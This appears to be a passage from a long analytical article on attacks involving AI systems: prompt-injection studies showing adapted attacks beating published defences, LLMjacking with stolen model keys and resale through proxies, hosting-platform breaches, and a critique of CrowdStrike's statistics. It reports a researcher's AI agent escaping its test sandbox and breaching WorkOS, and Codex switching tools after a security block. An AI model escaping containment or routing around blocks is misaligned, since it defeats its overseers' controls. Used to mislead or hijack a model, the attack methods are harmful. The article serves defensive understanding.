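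Gong and colleagues tested seven models with both kinds of attack and allowed three tries for each task. Attacks that stayed close to the task succeeded more often against every model. On language tasks, attacks that introduced errors had success rates 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher than standard attacks. Even for Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection, standard attacks succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and attacks that introduced errors succeeded on 36.7%. The model seems to have learned to reject instructions that look out of place, which is easier than learning to reject instructions from the wrong person.

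Defences added to a model have had similar problems. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks, but when the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences, one that marks certain text with special separators and one that repeats the user's request after the outside material. Adapted attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. The researchers deliberately put no tight limit on computing power, so the results apply to determined attackers rather than typical spammers.

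### Fixing the model or limiting the damage

Model developers have good evidence that training helps. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on Gray Swan's test, and Opus 5 then improved on it. In Anthropic's own software, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder. If developers can keep cutting the success rate of attacks like this, prompt injection might become too unreliable for most criminals to use.

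But no failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of around 2% in similar scenarios, and attackers can try different ones. Willison argued in January 2025 that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless in security, because an attacker will look for the 1% it misses. That standard is fair for an agent with access to a customer database, where one successful attack could expose every customer's data, though it is too harsh for an email filter, which is useful even if it misses some spam.

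In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that organisations may never be able to eliminate prompt injection and should design their systems to reduce its effects. OpenAI conceded that month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Google's Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

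*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of these attacks is impossible in models of the present design. The proof has three parts. These models turn the owner's words and a stranger's words into the same kind of internal data, so they can't reliably recover who wrote what. The stranger's words then help determine the model's next action. Training can't fix this, because it covers a limited number of examples and people can word the same instruction in endless ways.

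The proof rules out guaranteed protection, but the success rate of attacks could still be very low, so the proof is consistent with Anthropic's results. It also applies only to models without an enforced separation between instructions and data. Researchers are looking for ways to enforce that separation, and the survey of language model vulnerabilities lists several, including blocks of text that a model can read but never obey, and internal records of where each piece of text came from. Such labels are hard to enforce because today's models can read a label and still follow instructions in the text it marks.

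For now, there is a stronger case for assuming that attackers will occasionally fool the model and designing the surrounding system to limit the harm. Dziemian and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their competition, because closely related attacks worked on nine models from different companies. They recommend systems that restrict what an agent can do and stop outside text from influencing which actions it takes.

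Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data wouldn't stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that false information can mislead an agent that obeys no outside instructions. If a criminal emails the scheduling company an invoice in a supplier's name with a different bank account, an agent whose job is to pay invoices might send the money there. This fraud, which also works on people, doesn't require the email to contain any instructions for the AI.

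## Stolen keys and tokens for AI services

A thief with a valid key to a company's model account doesn't have to trick the model, because the service treats every request made with the key as the company's own. The Global Threat Report describes one attempt to use an AI service this way, with credentials that CrowdStrike had planted as bait. By November 2026, investigators were describing real victims with bills of up to a million dollars.

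### What a thief can do with a key

People who log in to a cloud service may have to enter a code from their phone as well as a password. The scheduling company's software runs unattended and can't do that, so the key alone is usually enough to use its model account.

A model supplier's key may only let the holder run models, whereas a cloud access key gives the holder all of its owner's permissions in the cloud account, such as starting servers or reading stored files. An access token often lets one service act for a user in another, as when an email agent reads an employee's mailbox.

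A thief can therefore run models at the victim's expense, sell that access, or read data in the systems the service connects to. The first two are called LLMjacking, a term from 2024 modeled on "cryptojacking", the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Sysdig also uses the term for the use of model servers that their owners left open to anyone.

Google's investigators found that attackers most often got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). One group, UNC6993, also set up a web page that posed as a way to join a group of language model users. The page sent visitors to the real model service and got them to copy a block of data and paste it back. The data contained an active access token, so the attackers didn't need the visitor's password or the login code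 from their phone.

Attackers also get keys from poisoned packages and AI gateways. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that attackers poisoned LiteLLM again in October 2026 and, within about four and a half hours of the release, were checking which AI models the stolen cloud logins could use.

### CrowdStrike's bait

CrowdStrike set up its honeypot to see what thieves do with credentials like those stolen in the November 2025 npm attack. In one case, CrowdStrike reports, someone used the planted credentials to explore the account and tried to run a Claude 3 model in seven regions.

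Cloud providers divide their data centres into regions, and an account may be able to use a model in one region but not in another. Trying seven regions is a quick way to find one where the account has access. Each region can also have its own request limit, so a thief with access to several can send more requests.

The experiment shows that at least one thief thought AI access was worth checking for. CrowdStrike describes only an attempt to run the model, and one case can't show how common such attempts are. The thief may also have had no connection to the npm malware, because anyone who searched GitHub could have found the bait.

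Many people who search GitHub for keys use automated programs. The security company Entro ran a similar test, and its *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports that a script tried one key less than 10 minutes after Entro exposed it. Other requests seemed to come from a normal web browser, which Entro took as a sign that people were trying the keys by hand.

### A refused request and a completed form

The *2026 Threat Hunting Report* describes a much larger case from May 2026, this time with a real victim. The attacker had a long-term access key for a cloud account. Such a key keeps working until someone cancels it.

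The attacker first queried the cloud service to find out which account the key belonged to. They then checked whether the account could start servers and create network rules, using a test mode that reports permissions without carrying out the request. They also tried to run a language model but were blocked. According to one error message, nobody had completed a form about how the customer planned to use the models.

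The attacker used the key to create a temporary session with an administrator policy, and named the session to look like a person's normal login. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker then logged in to the cloud service's website and submitted the form. The form was a weak obstacle because a thief can easily invent a plausible purpose.

CrowdStrike calls this "elevated access", but it also says the temporary session had the same permissions as the compromised user. The stolen key must therefore have had very broad permissions from the start. The session probably made those permissions easier to use rather than adding new ones. If the key could only run models the company already used, the attacker could not have got past the first refusal.

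After dealing with the form, the attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second. The service then began throttling, which means rejecting requests from an account that sends too many too quickly. CrowdStrike recorded few requests after that.

### Signs that the attacker was selling access

CrowdStrike thinks most of these requests came from the attacker's customers, who were using the stolen account through a proxy, a server that passes on other people's requests. The requests varied widely in length, went to many different models in many regions, and produced a wide range of error messages. One person running one program would tend to send similar requests and repeat the same mistakes.

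A second group of requests contained only one or a few words each, and most went to the same large model in a single region. Such requests would be useless for real work, but they are enough to check that a service is still running, which a seller would have reason to do.

The evidence is circumstantial, and CrowdStrike calls its conclusion only likely. The speed supports that conclusion, though. One thief would have little apparent reason to suddenly need 1,700 answers a second, but a business that already had customers could produce that much traffic as soon as it added a new key.

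Unit 42 has investigated businesses of this kind, which it calls transfer stations. They advertise cheap access to leading models, often on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Many use the same few open-source programs to manage their stolen keys and bill their customers. In some of Unit 42's cases, attackers added stolen credentials to a transfer station within minutes.

Many customers are programmers who want to pay less, and others live where the supplier doesn't offer the model. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* also lists people whom a supplier has banned and organisations in countries under sanctions. Some customers may want large numbers of answers from a leading model to train their own, which is called distillation. Customers take a risk too, because according to Unit 42 the seller can pass their requests to a worse model or search their conversations for sensitive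 data.

Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign that came to light in January 2026, which the security company Pillar named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. The attackers looked for open model servers and MCP servers, tested them, and sold access to those that worked. According to the article, honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. Because these were attacks on decoys, the figure doesn't indicate how many companies the attackers robbed.

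CrowdStrike classifies LLMjacking under a MITRE ATLAS technique called cost harvesting, defined as deliberately running up a victim's costs to cause financial harm. This definition fits resale poorly, because a seller wants the account to keep working, and a huge bill makes the victim more likely to notice and cancel the key.

### A slower attack in October

Attackers in a later case were much better at avoiding throttling. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), a post for the security company Wiz, describes what happened to a company's key after attackers stole it from a platform where the company ran its software.

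Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested the key by requesting Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then Opus 5.5, which worked. For the next few days the key received only 14 to 120 requests a day. Another company's stolen key received matching requests about a minute apart, so Read and McCarthy think one program was checking that both still worked.

Four days after the first test, the attackers sent one request to each of many models from different suppliers. A few hours later, they looked up the account's limits and began sending requests in bulk. They sent about 800,000 in 30 hours, and about 90% succeeded. Three quarters of the successful requests went to Opus models.

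The average was about seven requests a second, far below the rate in CrowdStrike's case. The key also let the attackers use a setting that spreads requests over many regions, and the service throttled only about 6% of the requests. A limit on requests per second therefore did little against an attacker who had learned how the limits worked, although it stopped one who sent everything at once. The attack ended when someone dealt with the key.

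### What a victim might have to pay

Neither CrowdStrike nor Read and McCarthy give the victim's bill, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppliers charge by the token, which here means a small piece of text, often part of a word, not an access token. They usually charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads.

The calculation needs three assumptions:

- The model costs $5 per million text tokens read and $25 per million written. These are round figures for illustration, not a particular supplier's current prices.
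- A short request has the model read 2,000 text tokens and write 500. A long request, such as one from a coding assistant that sends whole files, has it read 50,000 and write 1,000.
- All 200,000 requests in CrowdStrike's case succeeded, as did 90% of the 800,000 in the October case.

A short request then costs 1 cent for reading and 1.25 cents for writing, or 2.25 cents in total. A long one costs 25 cents for reading and 2.5 cents for writing.

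| | Short requests | Long requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one request | $0.0225 | $0.275 |
| CrowdStrike's case, 200,000 requests in two minutes | $4,500 | $55,000 |
| October case, 720,000 successful requests in 30 hours | $16,200 | $198,000 |

The figures for CrowdStrike's case are probably too high, because many of the requests produced errors and a supplier would not normally charge for answers that were never generated. Cheaper models would also reduce both bills. The length of the requests affects the bill most, so the number of requests is a poor measure of the damage.

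Investigators' figures fall in a similar range. Unit 42 says transfer stations can send tens of millions of requests a day and run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, or between a fraction of a cent and about five cents a request. Google saw charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and a total of $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves. Reaching $100,000 would take about 4.4 million requests at 2.25 cents each, or about 364,000 long requests.

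Sysdig estimated in 2024 that a thief using Claude 3 Opus could cost a victim over $100,000 a day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes attacks that actually cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills.

Bills can grow this large because many suppliers set no default usage limit and charge only at the end of a billing period. According to Unit 42, a thief with a privileged account can also remove any spending limit and turn off the alerts. It adds that victims have very little chance of getting their money back from the supplier, which ran the model for requests made with a valid key.

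### Keys that other companies store

A company that protects its own machines well can still have its keys stolen if someone else holds copies. Many programmers run their software on hosting platforms and store its passwords and keys there as environment variables, so a thief who breaks into one platform may get the keys of many companies.

Read and McCarthy counted at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed break-ins in October 2026. All the public reports described attackers looking for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI. Railway was one of the platforms. In its statement, *Security Disclosure*, Cooper (2026) wrote that the attack seemed to be part of a series aimed at companies that run AI models. Railway asked those companies to cancel the exposed keys before anyone could use them.

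The thieves may have taken more than AI credentials. Read and McCarthy mention an allegation that someone stole about $371,000 in cryptocurrency with keys from Railway. They also found no single flaw or supplier behind all nine break-ins, so several groups that wanted the same thing could have carried them out.

In August, attackers broke into Zeabur, a Taiwanese platform, and used its customers' keys for OpenAI and Anthropic models, which cost the customers money, according to the OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026). Zeabur invited the customers to claim compensation. It disclosed another incident in October, and Read and McCarthy report that it is closing down as a result.

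Northflank (the last of the nine platforms), Trigger.dev and WorkOS disclosed security incidents between 30 October and 2 November. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) grouped them on 4 November, but the companies' own statements describe quite different events.

The clearest case of stolen AI keys involves Northflank, a hosting platform. Northflank's *Status Page* (2026) records a security alert at 11:43 UTC on 30 October. Just over two hours later, the company told customers to "assume all environment variables have been decrypted" and to replace every key. By 15:12, several customers had confirmed that someone had used their AI keys. KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) noted the next day that the company had not disclosed how many customers this affected, which AI suppliers' keys the thieves had used, or how they had got in.

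Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies' software, disclosed its break-in on 1 November. In *Security Disclosure*, its technology chief, Allam (2026), wrote that an attacker had accessed the environment variables of some customer organisations, and that the company had blocked the method of attack and emailed those affected. Allam didn't mention AI keys, but some of the variables may well have contained them, judging by what programmers usually store there. Read and McCarthy included Trigger.dev in their list of incidents but noted that it had released no technical details.

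WorkOS sells login systems to software companies. Its *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, said that an intruder had got into an internal tool used by the company's sales team. The intruder obtained customers' contact details, account histories, and summaries of sales calls and support conversations. The break-in turned out not to be a theft of AI keys. WorkOS had found signs of an AI-assisted attack program.

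Four days later the company identified the intruder as a security researcher's AI agent. The researcher had been testing the agent's hacking skills when it escaped from its isolated test environment, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). The researcher was using ARTEX, one of the AI attack frameworks that McCarthy and Ramati, in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (2026), blame for a surge in cloud break-ins. The agent found the sales tool open to the internet and got in with a weak, predictable credential meant only for use on programmers' own machines. An outside forensics firm checked the researcher's evidence against WorkOS's logs. The researcher said they had deleted the data without sharing it.

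"AI-linked" fairly describes the WorkOS incident, but AI was the intruder there, not the target. Only Northflank has confirmed that someone used stolen AI keys. Of the three incidents, one is a confirmed case of LLMjacking, one is a possible case and one was an accident.

### The chat assistant with access to customer records

The attackers in the 2025 theft from Salesloft wanted data rather than the use of a model. Salesloft sells Drift, a chat assistant that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and pass promising ones to the sales team. To do this, Drift needs access to the companies' other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. In August, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to enter those systems at Salesloft's customers.

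To connect an assistant like Drift to another system, a company logs in to that system once and approves the connection. The system then gives the assistant an access token, which it can use from then on without a password or a code from someone's phone. As with the session tokens at Mittwald, a thief needs only a copy of the token, however strong the company's passwords are.

CrowdStrike puts the case under software supply chains, which is reasonable because the attackers reached many companies through one supplier they all trusted. The case can also count as an attack through an AI integration, because the attackers misused access that companies had given to an AI assistant.

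A good argument against the second label is that the attackers didn't have to send the assistant any messages, and tokens from a connected calendar or survey program could have given access to the same records. On that view, Drift's use of AI was incidental to the attack, as AI was in some of the cases where attackers used AI servers to mine cryptocurrency.

Still, an AI assistant is usually more useful when it can reach more systems, so companies have a strong reason to give it broad access. The scheduling company's email agent needs the mailbox and the order database to answer even a simple question about a booking. Each connection adds a token that someone could steal, perhaps from a supplier whose security the company can't inspect. The Drift theft is therefore good evidence of the risk of connecting AI tools to business data, though it provides little evidence about weaknesses in the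 AI itself.

A similar break-in at Vercel, a large hosting platform, came to light in April 2026. Trend Micro reports that attackers compromised an application from the AI company Context.ai that had permission to use Google Workspace, Google's email and office software. They used it to get into Vercel's internal systems and exposed the environment variables of a reportedly limited number of customer projects. Vercel (2026) confirmed the access to its internal systems and closed the incident in October. Programmers often keep model keys in environment variables, so a thief who starts with an AI tool's access to data can also end up with keys for running models.

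## What the figures show about growth

The cases so far show that attackers have misused other people's AI in several ways, but not whether they now do it more often. Finding that out would require counting attacks on AI systems in two successive years by the same rules, and allowing for any change in the number of organisations monitored. The Global Threat Report describes a growing attack surface but gives no yearly count of attacks on it. The report's best-known number, a rise of 89%, does not measure those attacks.

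### What the 89% counts

CrowdStrike reports "an 89% increase in the number of attacks by AI-enabled adversaries" from 2024 to 2025. "AI-enabled" describes the attackers, and their targets may have no AI. If the ransomware gang PUNK SPIDER encrypts the files of a manufacturer that has never bought an AI product, the attack presumably still counts.

The wording soon became looser. In the headline of its February press release, "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", CrowdStrike applied the label to the attacks themselves. In its August follow-up, CrowdStrike wrote that the activity had surged as attackers used AI to work faster and to "directly target AI infrastructure", but nothing in the February report connects the 89% with such targets. CyberScoop's article on the August report, *CrowdStrike*, gives the 89% as the rise "during the past year", although the figure compares 2025 with 2024.

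### How CrowdStrike may have reached it

CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it calculated the 89%, but one chart in the report provides some evidence by comparing the number of incidents in 2024 and 2025 for four groups that use AI. Incidents rose 109% for FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, 134% for PUNK SPIDER, 16% for FANCY BEAR and 88% for RENAISSANCE SPIDER, a criminal group that used AI to translate its lures into Ukrainian. The executive summary (CrowdStrike, 2026) repeats the chart.

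PUNK SPIDER's 134% increase is the best clue to what the AI chart counts. CrowdStrike's ransomware chapter reports the same percentage rise for all the gang's intrusions. It observed 198 in 2025, which implies about 85 the year before. The match suggests that the AI chart also counts all the gang's intrusions, although the gang appears there because it runs scripts written by AI. CrowdStrike doesn't say in how many of the 198 intrusions it found such a script.

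FANCY BEAR's entry also suggests that the chart includes attacks made without AI. A percentage rise requires a number above zero for 2024, but the only use of AI that CrowdStrike describes for this group began in mid-2025, with LAMEHUG, the malware that queried a language model. Unless FANCY BEAR was already using AI in some way that CrowdStrike doesn't mention, the attacks counted for 2024 must have been made without it.

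This is an inference, and the matching percentages could be a coincidence. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that intrusions through fraudulent phone calls also rose 134% between 2024 and 2025. That increase has no obvious connection to PUNK SPIDER's total. PUNK SPIDER may also have used AI in the same share of its attacks in both years, in which case its attacks with AI would have risen 134%. But the simplest explanation is that CrowdStrike decided which groups use AI and then counted all of those groups' attacks.

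An invented example shows how much the method matters. Gang A attacks 40 companies in 2024 and 80 in 2025, and uses AI in 10 attacks each year. Gang B attacks 60 companies each year, and uses AI in no attacks in 2024 and two in 2025.

| What the analyst counts | 2024 | 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in which a gang used AI | 10 | 12 | 20% |
| All attacks by gangs that had used AI by the end of 2025 | 100 | 140 | 40% |
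| All attacks by gangs that had used AI by the end of the year shown | 40 | 140 | 250% |

The chart includes 2024 incidents for FANCY BEAR, so it fits the 40% method best. This method avoids the absurd 250% figure, but it still counts all 60 of Gang B's attacks because of two experiments.

The way groups get labeled as AI users may add a further bias. Investigators who see 198 intrusions by a gang have more chances to find an AI-written script than investigators who see ten. Growing groups are therefore more likely to get the label, so labeled groups will show growth even if AI didn't contribute to it.

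The 89% may also depend heavily on a few very active groups. In the year to June 2026, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA alone accounted for 44% of the intrusions CrowdStrike recorded against technology companies. The group relies on AI to get its members hired under false identities, so the label fits, but a fraudulent employee is very different from a ransomware attack.

The figure suggests that groups using AI became much more active in 2025. To attribute the increase to AI, CrowdStrike would need to show that activity grew more slowly among comparable groups that don't use AI, but it gives no figure for them. It reports a smaller rise, 38%, for Chinese state-linked activity, but some of those groups may use AI too.

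### Techniques, leads and intrusions in the August report

The August follow-up comes closer to measuring attacks on AI, because CrowdStrike sorted the techniques it observed by the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. Between July 2025 and June 2026, 16% of the ATLAS techniques it observed fell under "AI Model Access", which covers ways to gain some access to an AI model. Another 8% fell under "Impact", which covers disrupting or sabotaging an organisation's AI. The most common Impact technique was cost harvesting, which is how CrowdStrike classifies LLMjacking.

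CrowdStrike doesn't publish the total behind these percentages, so the 16% could mean 16 observations out of 100 or 1,600 out of 10,000. CrowdStrike also gives no shares for the previous year, and comparing shares between years might mislead. If many more attackers began using chatbots to write their commands, the share for attacks on AI could fall even if the number of those attacks rose.

A share of techniques is also different from a share of attacks. One LLMjacking case can involve a stolen account, access to a model and a large bill, which ATLAS lists as separate techniques. CrowdStrike's examples of AI Model Access also include the break-in where an attacker installed a cryptocurrency miner, though it describes no attempt to use a model in that case. SiliconANGLE cites the 16% after stating that attackers are now probing AI infrastructure directly. CrowdStrike's individual cases support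 that statement, but the percentage adds little evidence for it.

CrowdStrike's most heavily promoted August figure is about detection leads, the events that its systems pick out for closer inspection. In the report, CrowdStrike says that leads triggered by AI agents are "tracking at 2.5x the rate of human-triggered leads", meaning 250 leads from agents for every 100 from people. In the press release, it makes a different claim, that agent-triggered leads "grew at 2.5x the rate". If leads from people rose from 100 to 110 while leads from agents rose from 20 to 25, the agents' leads would have grown 2.5 times as fast but would still be far fewer.

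The report's version is almost certainly right. CrowdStrike's landing page for the report also compares the two rates directly. Adam Meyers, the company's head of counter adversary operations, told reporters that agents had "surged past human triggers", according to CyberScoop. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior At 2.5 Times The Rate* (2026) dates the measurement to the first quarter of 2026, so it covers three months rather than the report's full year.

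CrowdStrike's 14 million leads a day and 36,000 customer warnings a year amount to about 140,000 leads per warning. Several leads can belong to the same warning, but the ratio is so high that very few leads can be attacks. CrowdStrike does not say how many of the agents behind its leads belonged to attackers, how many were companies' own agents under an attacker's control, and how many were working as intended.

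CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026), a July blog post, gives the example of an agent that was supposed to share files with colleagues and tried to do so through a public file-sharing service. A white paper with almost the same title, CrowdStrike's *AIDR*, adds that the agent succeeded and exposed the data, and that nobody had compromised the agent. The exposure was a serious mistake by a company's own software, not an attack on AI.

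Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* shows how ordinary work by agents can produce such leads. Sophos, a competitor of CrowdStrike, searched a week of records from Windows computers in June 2026 for AI coding agents that had triggered rules meant to catch attackers. In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the programming language Python from its official website using a Windows tool that attackers often use for downloads. Sophos' software blocked the attempt. Codex tried several variations and then switched to another tool that attackers also use.

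In another case, an agent automating a web browser decrypted the browser's stored credentials. Sophos thought this was almost certainly harmless, but that blocking it was right because password thieves do the same thing. More than half of the blocked activity, counted by machine, involved access to credentials. Sophos warned that its sample was small and that it could not establish the purpose of everything it found. It called the shift in what its rules detect "not large yet", a much more measured description than CrowdStrike's.

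Meyers concluded only that the 2.5 figure shows how widely people use AI. That seems right, since the figure mostly measures how much work CrowdStrike's customers now give to agents. It still matters for attacks on AI, because malware that sends instructions to a coding assistant, as the Nx malware did, is harder to notice when legitimate assistants trigger the same alarms all day.

CrowdStrike also reports that intrusions of all kinds rose by about 4%, after a 27% rise the year before. The two figures aren't comparable, because earlier editions counted only intrusions in which a person typed commands inside the victim's systems, while the 2026 edition also includes automated attacks. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it recounted the previous year to include them. If it did, the 4% is a fair comparison with the previous year. If it didn't, intrusions of the kind counted earlier must have grown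 by less than 4%, or even declined.

CrowdStrike attributes the slowdown to attackers putting more time into complex campaigns. That may be true, but the changed method makes it hard to test. Attacks by groups that use AI rose 89% while the total rose 4%, although the two figures cover different periods. If both trends held over the same period, either those groups were a small part of the total or other groups became less active. Neither fits well with the idea that AI has brought a general surge in attacks.

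### Figures that change between documents

The clearest example of a changed figure is unrelated to AI. In the February report, CrowdStrike says that the number of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploited before anyone had publicly disclosed them, rose by 42% in 2025. The press release instead gives 42% as a share of vulnerabilities: "42% of vulnerabilities were exploited before public disclosure".

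If attackers used 50 zero-days one year and 71 the next, that would be a 42% increase, but it wouldn't show what share of all flaws were zero-days. The 42% share in the release can't be true of vulnerabilities in general. According to Expert Insights, CrowdStrike counted 48,000 newly published vulnerabilities in 2025, and 42% of those would be about 20,000, while the report mentions "dozens" of zero-days. Perhaps the release's figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited, but the report doesn't give a share for those either.

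Other figures changed in smaller ways outside the report. On the report's landing page, CrowdStrike (2026) says ChatGPT came up in "criminal forums" 550% more than any other model. The report's count includes posts by people who aren't criminals, and much of the discussion concerned new versions and service outages. CyberScoop reports Meyers' figure for August as 88% of vulnerabilities "weaponized through AI within 48 hours". In the report, the 88% refers to attacks on flaws for which someone had already published a working demonstration, and CrowdStrike notes that exploitation this fast began before AI was common in this kind of research.

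These changes, and the February release's claim about AI tools at more than 90 organisations, all make a figure sound more alarming or more closely related to AI. They may be honest mistakes by people condensing a long document, and the landing page does give the 42% correctly. But most readers see the shorter version, and journalists tend to quote it.

### What other organisations have counted

One of the stricter outside measures is CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. After listing the Langflow flaw from CrowdStrike's report in 2025, CISA added at least five more in Langflow and LiteLLM in 2026:

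- In March it added the Langflow flaw that attackers had exploited within a day of the advisory.
- In May it added another flaw in Langflow, as GajShield's *CISA Adds Exploited Langflow and Trend Micro Apex One Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) reports.
- In June it added the LiteLLM flaw in the connector test, which Vulners' *LiteLLM Flaw CVE-2026-42271 Exploited in the Wild, Chains to Unauthenticated RCE* also covers.
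- In August it added a further Langflow flaw, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, according to Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*.
- On 2 September it added another flaw in LiteLLM.

This is some of the better evidence that attackers are exploiting AI software more often. But the list counts flaws, not victims, so a flaw used once counts as much as one used a thousand times. The number of known flaws in all software is also rising quickly. Expert Insights reports that 43,000 had been published in 2026 by early August, 62% more than at the same point in 2025. Some increase in exploited AI flaws would therefore be likely even if attackers had no special interest in AI.

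The September additions also show how much such counts depend on what qualifies as AI software. CISA listed seven flaws that day. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) led with LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette. In *Three-of-Seven CISA KEV Additions Now Target AI Infrastructure*, Callahan also counted three, but included JFrog Artifactory, a store for software packages, instead of Kestra. Callahan called the seven flaws the first batch in which AI components made up nearly half.

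Only LiteLLM is made specifically for working with language models, while the other three are general-purpose tools. The number of AI flaws among the seven is therefore one if only LiteLLM counts, or four if the general-purpose tools are included.

Internet scans measure how many servers are exposed, but not how often they are attacked. Fudan researchers found about 3,200 MCP servers without a login, more than six times the 492 Trend Micro had found earlier, but the two teams used different search methods and criteria. Trend Micro's own follow-up is a better guide to growth. It found that the company's count had almost tripled within months, so attackers have more servers to target.

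The American telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches draws on far more than one security company's customers. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents and 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches, which was more common than using stolen credentials for the first time. It also reports that employees' use of AI tools their company had not approved tripled to 45%.

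None of these headline results counts attacks on AI. The 45% figure suggests that the attack surface is growing in a way that is hard to control, because a company can't easily protect tools it doesn't know about. The data is from 2025, so it doesn't include the Mastra attack or the thefts from hosting platforms in October 2026.

Verizon's 31% changed meaning in the same way as CrowdStrike's figures. It is the share of breaches that start with flaws in software of any kind, whether or not anyone used AI, but Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) presented it as a figure for AI-related breaches. Verizon (2026) had invited the mistake in its press release by describing these as breaches that start with software flaws "in an AI world".

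The only outside figure presented as a direct count of AI incidents is the least convincing. CrowdStrike's white paper cites nearly 16,000 confirmed AI-related security incidents in 2025, up 49%, from an article in the *Journal of Information Security*. The white paper doesn't explain what made an incident AI-related. The article came out in January 2026, leaving very little time to confirm incidents from all of 2025. The figure is also about half the number of incidents of all kinds in Verizon's collection. If it is accurate, "AI-related" must cover much more than attacks on AI systems, and probably includes attacks by people who used AI. CrowdStrike's use of an outside figure also suggests that it had no total of its own ready to publish.

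Attacks on AI very probably became more common in 2026. CISA listed more exploited flaws in AI software, companies exposed more AI tools to attackers, and thieves broke into a series of hosting platforms and looked for model keys. But the evidence doesn't support any particular percentage. Even Google, which reported a 32% rise in malicious instructions on web pages, didn't publish the underlying counts. An increase from a handful of known cases to a few dozen would be enough to explain most of this evidence.

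### How far to trust CrowdStrike's data

CrowdStrike says very little about its methods. It describes them in one sentence on the February report's landing page, which is that the findings are based on its own threat intelligence from 2025. On the August report's page, it adds that some statistics cover only part of the year, but doesn't specify which ones.

CrowdStrike will see more attacks if it gains customers, even if each customer faces no more than before. A rate per thousand protected machines would correct for this, but CrowdStrike publishes the growth in attacks without one. In 2025 it also extended its threat hunting to records from other companies' security products, which gave its analysts more places to find attacks.

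Better detection has a similar effect. CrowdStrike credits its own hunting with part of the 37% increase it found in attacks against cloud systems. The same could easily be true of AI, because analysts who have recently started looking for AI-written scripts and sorting attacks by ATLAS technique will find cases they would have missed or classified differently a few years ago.

CrowdStrike undercounts attacks on AI because it can't see some systems, such as machines without its sensor and AI services on suppliers' computers. Companies that put an AI server online as an experiment may be less likely to protect it with expensive security software. Attacks on AI could therefore be more common than CrowdStrike's records show, and could be growing at a different rate.

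CrowdStrike's commercial interest is clearest in its use of the 2.5 figure. It published the July blog post, 19 days before the August report, to promote its product for detecting and stopping threats to AI systems. In the white paper, it uses the same figure to argue that companies need a new category of security product, which it says it is pioneering. It also uses the figure to argue that hiring more analysts can't solve the problem in *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, a sales page for an AI assistant that helps security teams.

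The figure is a better argument for buying the AI assistant than the protection product. If agents produce most of the leads, someone has to sort through them, even if every agent is harmless. To decide whether it needs protection from attacks on its AI, a company would have to know how many of those leads were attacks. CrowdStrike is well placed to find out, so its decision to advertise the larger, vaguer number is a good reason for caution.

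This interest probably affects CrowdStrike's choice and wording of figures more than their accuracy. The analysts often write things that don't help sales, such as their cautious conclusions about LAMEHUG and prompt injection. They also disclosed that the method behind the 4% figure had changed. Many of the companies that have checked or added to CrowdStrike's findings, including Sophos and Wiz, also sell security products.

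CrowdStrike's data also has an advantage over most outside counts because the company sees intrusions as they happen. According to the July blog post, its sensor runs on hundreds of millions of machines and was already recording what programs do there when AI agents became a security problem. Public databases depend largely on victims noticing and reporting attacks, and many companies do neither. In the LLMjacking case from May, CrowdStrike could follow the thief step by step, whereas a victim's public statement would probably have mentioned little beyond the bill.

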